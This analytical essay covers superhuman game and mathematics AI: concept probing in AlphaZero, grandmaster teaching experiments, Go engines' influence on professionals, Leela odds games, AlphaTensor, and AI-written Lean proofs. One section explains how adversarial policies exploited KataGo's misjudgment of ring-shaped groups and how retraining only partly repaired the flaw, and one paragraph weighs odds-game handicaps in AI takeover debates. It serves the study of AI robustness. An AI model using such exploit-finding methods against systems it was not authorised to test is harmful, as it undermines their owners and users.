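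Most concepts became no more readable after about the tenth of the network's twenty layers, and much of what the later layers do remains unexplained. These layers may hold chess knowledge that people lack, or they may just turn an evaluation into a choice of move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

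Before seeing the other results, Kramnik also studied games between four versions of AlphaZero from different points in the first eighth of its training. He thought the earliest version misvalued the pieces, and that the later ones differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. The probes also showed that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. A strong player could therefore explain why one of these early versions beat another.

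AlphaZero's opening preferences depend partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and compared the priors in a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening. Two networks gave a knight move, the Berlin defence, a prior of about 90%. The other two gave a pawn move priors of 86% and 89%. Many people today consider the two moves equally good. One trained network's near-certain preference may therefore be due to chance, which is a problem for any experiment that uses AlphaZero's choice as the right answer.

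### Finding concepts to teach

Schut and colleagues used it that way when they tried to teach grandmasters something new. Their example of AlphaZero's queen move to c1 comes from this project. The journal version is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They treat a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find one, they ran AlphaZero's search on a position and took two lines from its tree, the preferred one and a clearly worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the numbers after t moves of the worse one. They looked for a vector v for which

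v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Each side of the inequality is the sum of the entries of v multiplied by the matching internal numbers. The vector therefore gives a score that is never lower along the preferred line than along the worse one. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros also satisfies it but is useless. Among the other solutions, the method favours the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. The researchers used several worse lines for each position, branching off at different points, so that the vector was less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

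The result comes with a set of other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. These positions can serve as puzzles, but the result has no name or explanation.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates twice:

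- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of the network that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They extracted the main patterns in the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's games, and did the same for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

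About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but some grandmaster may still have had the idea.

### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first chose a move in each of a set of puzzles, usually four per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with the lines from AlphaZero's search, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster looked at between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting repeats.

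| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they found 13 of 52 moves before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. So even without teaching, they found a quarter of the moves that the filters had selected as unlike human play.

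On White's ninth move in one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes back to e3. White's bishop takes two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn's move to h6 weakens the shelter of Black's king.

A few moves later, Black attacks White's queen, and White captures a knight instead of saving the queen. Black takes the queen and White takes a bishop in return. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 and would be losing without it.

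Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster missed how they worked together here. On this concept, the same player scored zero out of four before the lesson and two out of four after it.

### How much the test shows

The study had only four participants, so their individual scores are weak evidence. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

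The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the variation between concepts, with eight rises and two falls, implies at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain is still about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so there is some evidence of improvement, but less than the paper suggests.

The before and after tests used different puzzles, which Schut and colleagues assigned at random. This avoids a systematic difference in difficulty, but with a dozen puzzles per person, one test could easily have been harder by chance.

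A bigger problem is that no comparison group of players studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, although Schut and colleagues made that comparison when they taught the concepts to a network. The grandmasters may have learned only to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players of this level, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

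An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the bishop puzzle, the printed line shows that White shouldn't sacrifice the queen without the pawn on h6, but it doesn't show that the grandmaster's move was bad, because White could have continued differently. The Ruy Lopez result suggests that a separately trained AlphaZero might sometimes have given a different answer. An independent engine could have checked how much each of the grandmasters' choices weakened the player's position.

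### Failing to propose a move, misjudging it and understanding it

In the first set of puzzles, the grandmasters did not choose AlphaZero's move in 39 of the 52 cases. This doesn't show whether they never thought of the move or thought of it and rejected it. Schut and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. If AlphaZero's move was better in those cases, the players had thought of it but misjudged it.

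There is better evidence that the grandmasters could understand the moves once they had seen the lines. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to its own king. A grandmaster explained that the queen move keeps an enemy knight off a strong square, protects a pawn and supports the sacrifice. The same player called the move useful and the plan behind it "not natural". A grandmaster called another solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

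The players knew that AlphaZero had recommended these moves, so some of their praise may reflect its reputation, as may some of the later praise for move 37. They could also see the lines that followed, and without its line the bishop move to g5 looks like a waste of time. But in the longest solved endgames, strong players could not explain the moves even when they had the whole winning line.

None of these studies directly tests whether experts can judge a machine's move unaided. Researchers could test this by showing players two unlabelled moves, one chosen by the program and the other plausible but worse, and asking which is better. They could then repeat the question with the lines of play included to measure how much the lines helped.

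### What Go players learned from the programs

Professional Go players have studied the programs for years, so their play offers a much larger test of learning than a study of four grandmasters with a few dozen puzzles. *Computers and chess masters* summarises several studies of how the programs affected Go players' moves. Choi and colleagues found that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning appeared. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

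The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and a comparison by Shin and colleagues supports this. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new engines and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but that would not explain why the other players began to improve when they did.

Shin and colleagues also studied whether professionals' moves became more original. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found a marked increase in opening innovation, along with better moves, in games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* adds that greater novelty was associated with higher quality after the programs arrived, and takes this as a sign that the engines helped players devise untried strategies.

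Copying could produce the same pattern. If a player memorises an engine's opening and is the first to use it in a tournament, the move is new to human play but the player did not invent it. Copying would also raise the measured quality of moves if a similar engine grades them. To separate copying from invention, researchers have to exclude the moves that engines recommend and check whether the remaining new moves also improved.

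*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes work that replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero and counted how often the program chose the same move as the players. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The paper suggests that people copied the machine's solutions and kept using them, and mentions signs of a similar convergence in chess.

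Agreement had also been rising before 2017, when players had no such program to copy. Players were apparently already moving towards some of the machine's choices, so some moves they later took from the programs might have become common anyway.

Human players have learned from the programs but remain far weaker than them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player's rating has exceeded 3,900. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 5,185. If both ratings are on the same scale, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win only about one game in 1,600 against it. Players can copy an opening, but they have to find their own moves once the opponent departs from it.

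## Matches that superhuman programs lose

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe a program they trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Ordinary amateurs can beat this program, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo. KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move in those games, enough by their estimate to make it much stronger than the best human players.

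### Training against a single opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program, which they call an *adversary*, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use its weights. An adversary with random weights would have lost every game to the full program, so the adversary first played an early version of KataGo, then later versions, and then the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

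An earlier adversary had exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and it won 99.9% of its games. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates positions.

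### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would notice the danger and save the ring, but KataGo typically plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture it and win the game.

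For most of a game like this, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The numbers were fairly similar in the 25th layer, but a small fraction of them differed sharply in the 26th. The comparison shows where the network starts to treat rings differently, but not why.

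Giving KataGo more search helped, though not enough to make it safe.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million simulations, KataGo would need over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

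A likely reason for the slow improvement is that the search depends on the same network that makes the mistake. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it will tend to give low priors to moves that would save the ring and high values to positions where the ring is already lost. The search gets reliable information only from lines that reach the capture, where the rules remove the stones. By the time the capture is close enough for the search to reach, KataGo may have no defence left.

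One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it nine extra stones. A human professional given that large a head start would beat practically any opponent, according to Wang and colleagues. Other people have since used the attack against several strong programs from other developers.

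The adversary did much worse when it played programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its model of these opponents was inaccurate.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put all players on one scale. KataGo's rating predicted its results well against the opponents it normally met, but not against the adversary.

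### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games with KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

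Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept testing this defence as KataGo's training continued. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, adds that its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 simulations.

Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations without a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Wu, KataGo's main developer, added examples of both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that used a bigger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations.

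In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final version of KataGo usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

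Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from the type of network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. It might have learned a local rule for telling whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top professionals when it had enough search. A retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

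With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistake. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs significantly reduced the success rate of ring attacks from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

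Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the KataGo networks released in 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether new ring attacks would still work. In the experiments up to 2024, training against a known attack took little compute and mostly worked, but it did not protect KataGo against the next attack.

These defeats show that a program can beat every professional and still badly misjudge positions that a novice could learn to handle. But they also support part of the claim about search. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals trained with it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. KataGo's self-play had not removed it either. A program found it by training and searching with a good model of its opponent. Search also mattered during play, since the attacker that won 81% of its games won only 13% with its search switched off.

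The ring attack was not part of how people played, but they could copy it after studying the games, so it was not beyond human judgement. It is a good strategy only against opponents with this weakness. The adversary had an unusual advantage in finding it because it could train against a frozen copy of KataGo for as many games as it needed.

### Shin Jin-seo and the two extra stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo. He had a head start of two black stones, placed before KataGo's first move. The match reports do not describe a ring attack.

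Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2-1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Headlines such as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* leave out the handicap, although the article explains it. A 2-1 win on even terms would suggest that people had caught up with the best programs. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he believed that people could not beat the program on even terms, while three stones would give him the advantage.

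According to The Korea Times, the head start was worth about 18.5 points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning. Such estimates come from self-play, so the 99% roughly describes what would happen if the program played both sides, and it greatly overstated Shin's own chances. Before the match, he said he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

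In the first game, KataGo's second move approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. The move was probably a little worse than the usual ones, and Shin thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his preparation useless. On move 103 he tried to split KataGo's stones into two groups, and the estimate swung in KataGo's favour for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind by the program's estimate.

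Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He steered it early into a long corner sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. The sequence settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but on move 102 he cut a large white group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying that he would not have risked the cut if he had been short of time.

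Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, playing for territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. KataGo still gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, but Shin won because these gains were smaller than his starting lead.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The Korea Times writes that Shin spent months studying KataGo, though he himself said he prepared for a month.

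Three games are too few to estimate reliably how often Shin would win. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

### Chess with a piece missing

Shin thought KataGo was "too perfect" because it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. Chess programmers have tried to correct this in versions of Leela Chess Zero that play *odds* games, starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

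A program that starts a rook down will almost certainly lose against perfect play. If so, all its moves are equally good in Shannon's sense, because none changes the result. It can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, so it needs moves that make mistakes likely. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. Leela often has to give up a few more pawns to do so.

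More search can make a program play worse against people in odds games, where it starts without some of its pieces. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who stresses that some details are uncertain, says that Leela trained for odds games against Maia, a set of networks that imitate human players. Until recently, the commenter adds, Leela played worse with more than about 1,000 simulations, because its search rejected its best ideas by assuming that the opponent would find the refutation, which a person often would not.

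Special training for odds games seems to have made a large difference. In March 2024 an ordinary version of Leela, playing without a knight, lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games. A version adapted to odds later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9½–4½. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report from VnExpress, gives both results. It also covers the first match between a program and a grandmaster at knight odds with long time limits, which Joel Benjamin won in January 2025.

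The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The table shows the human player's time limit and the seconds added after each move. Leela always played quickly.

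| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | A few minutes (blitz) | 14 of 16 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2,473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
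| Rook | Players rated from 1,900 to 2,463, average 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster rated over 2,700 in blitz | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |

Leela's results without a rook correspond to an Elo rating of about 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the slow ones, a drop of almost 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero estimates that, in games with long time limits, a player rated about 2,600 would break even against Leela playing without a knight, and one rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela playing without a rook. The human player's thinking time therefore matters more than whether Leela gives up a knight or a rook.

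These estimates are rough. Benjamin won his match with a rating below 2,600, though the match lasted only eight games and Leela has improved since. Online results may also overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or switch to harder odds once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace. The slow games that Leela played without a rook are better evidence, because they were played at a Jerusalem tournament with prizes for wins and draws. But most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

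In Jerusalem, even players with an extra rook needed to play very accurately. Everyone who won scored at least 97% on an accuracy measure based on Stockfish's analysis, and some players who scored 90–92% lost. Leela usually won through complicated tactics that a master could find with enough time. The people who beat it simplified the position into a winning endgame. Shin had done something similar in his second game when he settled a quarter of the board early.

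### What a head start is worth

These matches show roughly how large an advantage in resources people need to offset a program's greater skill. Two extra stones were about enough for the world's best Go player, and an extra rook is about enough for a chess player rated 2,400 who has plenty of time. Greater skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, and the side with more material benefits from limiting its opponent's options.

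A rook handicap has no fixed value in rating points. How much it helps depends on who receives it, how long that player can think, and whether the program has learned to exploit human mistakes. In Go, Pelrine gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and won, while Shin needed a two-stone handicap against a later version, so a handicap's value also depends on whether the human knows of a weakness in the program.

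Even in games they know well, experts have misjudged how large a handicap a person needs against a program, and only actual games corrected them. Before Shin's match, some analysts thought a person might need six stones against the best programs. In chess, people made the opposite mistake. For decades, almost everyone assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any program in a slow game.

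The numbers from odds games, which come up in debates about AI takeover, do not apply to conflicts outside games. There is no standard unit for comparing money, weapons or legal authority with a rook, and nobody can replay a real conflict dozens of times to measure what each is worth. The rules of a game also stop the weaker side from bringing in resources from outside the board, and they make each player wait for the other to move. A player who is ahead can simplify the position until there are few enough moves to check them all, but the stronger side in an open-world conflict has no complete list of what its opponent could do next.

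## Search in mathematics and code, where results can be checked

A mathematician looking for a proof or a programmer looking for a faster algorithm can try anything they can write down, so they have far more options than a chess or Go player choosing among legal moves. But a computer can often check the finished proof or algorithm exactly, much as an endgame table shows whether a chess move wins. People can then confirm that a program's new result is correct without relying on the program's own score or on a win over a fallible opponent.

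### Matrix multiplication as a one-player game

In 2022 DeepMind used AlphaZero's method to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Take two 2 × 2 matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, read row by row. The usual method calculates

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

The standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices, because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

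DeepMind's program AlphaTensor searches for such methods by playing a one-player game called TensorGame. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) explains that the state of the game is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional block of numbers, which at the start represents the whole multiplication task. For 2 × 2 matrices the block has 64 entries, one for each combination of an a, a b and a c. An entry is 1 if the product of its a and b is one of the terms added to make its c, and 0 otherwise, so the block starts with eight 1s.

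Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of a's, a combination of b's and the results that their product is added to, and the program subtracts that contribution from the block. When every entry in the block is zero, the moves form a correct method. *ChatGPT is not all you need* (2023) says the score depends on how many operations the player needed, so shorter games are better.

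The usual method clears one entry per move and finishes in eight moves. One of Strassen's seven multiplications is (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which goes into c₁ and c₄. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, and each goes into two results, so the move changes eight entries. It clears two 1s and turns six 0s into −1s, which later moves have to cancel. This raises the number of nonzero entries in the block from eight to twelve. Starting with any of Strassen's other six multiplications would leave ten.

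A player who made only moves that showed immediate progress would therefore never begin Strassen's method. Its first move, like the rook offer in the minimax example, looks bad until the end of the sequence.

A move in the 4 × 4 game is three lists of 16 numbers. Even if each number could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 8 × 10²² (3⁴⁸) possible moves, so a program can only sample a few of them. Go has about 250 possible moves per turn.

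Sun and Li (2024) describe in *OpenTensor* how they reproduced AlphaTensor, including its Monte Carlo tree search. They trained their network partly on artificial examples, which are easy to make because adding up the contributions of a few randomly chosen moves gives a starting position with a known solution.

### What AlphaTensor found

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and Julian Laderman's method for 3 × 3 matrices, which takes 23 multiplications instead of 27. By combining the methods it found for small matrices, it improved the best known results for more than 70 larger sizes, with dimensions up to 12. Its small solutions also led to a general method for multiplying a vector by an n × n skew-symmetric matrix, one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. This method takes about n²/2 multiplications, down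 from n² for the earlier method.

AlphaTensor's methods for multiplying matrices were new to people, and anyone can confirm that they are correct by multiplying them out. But unlike an endgame table, which identifies the best move, they don't prove that fewer multiplications are impossible, so a person or another program could still find a shorter method.

The number of multiplications is also an imperfect measure of speed. When DeepMind included the running time on a particular chip in the reward, AlphaTensor found methods suited to that chip. Dean estimates that adapting AlphaGo's method to particular problems brings improvements of 5–30%. Her examples include AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, the second of which searched for faster sorting and hashing routines.

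AlphaTensor is good evidence that a search like AlphaGo's can find useful things outside board games, but weaker evidence that finding faster ways to multiply matrices requires such a search. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* approaches the same problem with constraint programming, a general technique for finding values that satisfy a set of conditions. It also points out that AlphaTensor needed a complex network and a week of training on 64 of Google's specialised chips.

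### AlphaEvolve's changes to programs

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, looks for better programs without treating them as moves in a game. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), a language model writes many candidate solutions as code, a scoring program ranks them, and the top tenth become the starting point for the next round. The system may repeat this tens of thousands of times.

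A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics, most of them about finding the largest or smallest possible value of something. The program matched the best known answer on most of the problems and improved on it in some. Because the team reported the whole set, the results are a better guide to how often the method finds something new than a list of successes would be. Tao was preparing two follow-up papers based on what the program found, so some of its new answers were also useful to people.

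Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The result was novel, as Move 37 was, but the method was different. AlphaEvolve searches by trying many possibilities and building on the better ones, but it does not look ahead along a tree of moves. Dean thinks that AlphaEvolve, despite its name, does not seem to descend conceptually from AlphaGo.

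### AlphaProof and the exact checking of proofs

AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaGo. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Proving a theorem in the proof assistant Lean resembles playing a game. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible move is to treat even and odd n separately. Lean then replaces the goal with two new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean calculates the effect of every step exactly, so a program that searches for proofs has as accurate a model of its moves as AlphaZero has in chess.

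Mathematics has no opponent, so self-play cannot supply harder problems as the program improves. According to Dong-A Ilbo, DeepMind instead translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning. When AlphaProof works on a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar ones and learns from trying to solve them.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving four of the six problems. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved the hardest of these four. The paper on this work appeared in Nature in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Olympiad problems already have known solutions, so the result shows skill at finding proofs but not the discovery of anything new.

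At the following year's olympiad, an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow partly because it has to prove any theorem it needs that is missing from Lean's library, while Gemini can cite the theorem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems moved from competition problems to famous unsolved ones. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results fully in Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress with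 Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If every published result counts as a success, the success rate was about 9%. This rate is more informative than a few famous successes, though OpenAI chose both the problems and the results to publish.

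*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, but does not claim to understand them.

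Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which require finding just one object that breaks a proposed rule. Most of the others are general proofs, so the model did much more than test many examples.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the expert panel that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

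### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results concerned the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Each of these zeros is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and the ones that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that their real part is always ½.

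Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only one part of the strip, a sliver that narrows higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked.

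On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. *The statement is right.* Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
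2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

One checker took 28 minutes to check an AI's claimed solution to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as open because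 its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, but they had no proof, and few expected one so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. In one respect it is more like the 262-move chess endgame, because it is almost certainly correct but people cannot yet explain it. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

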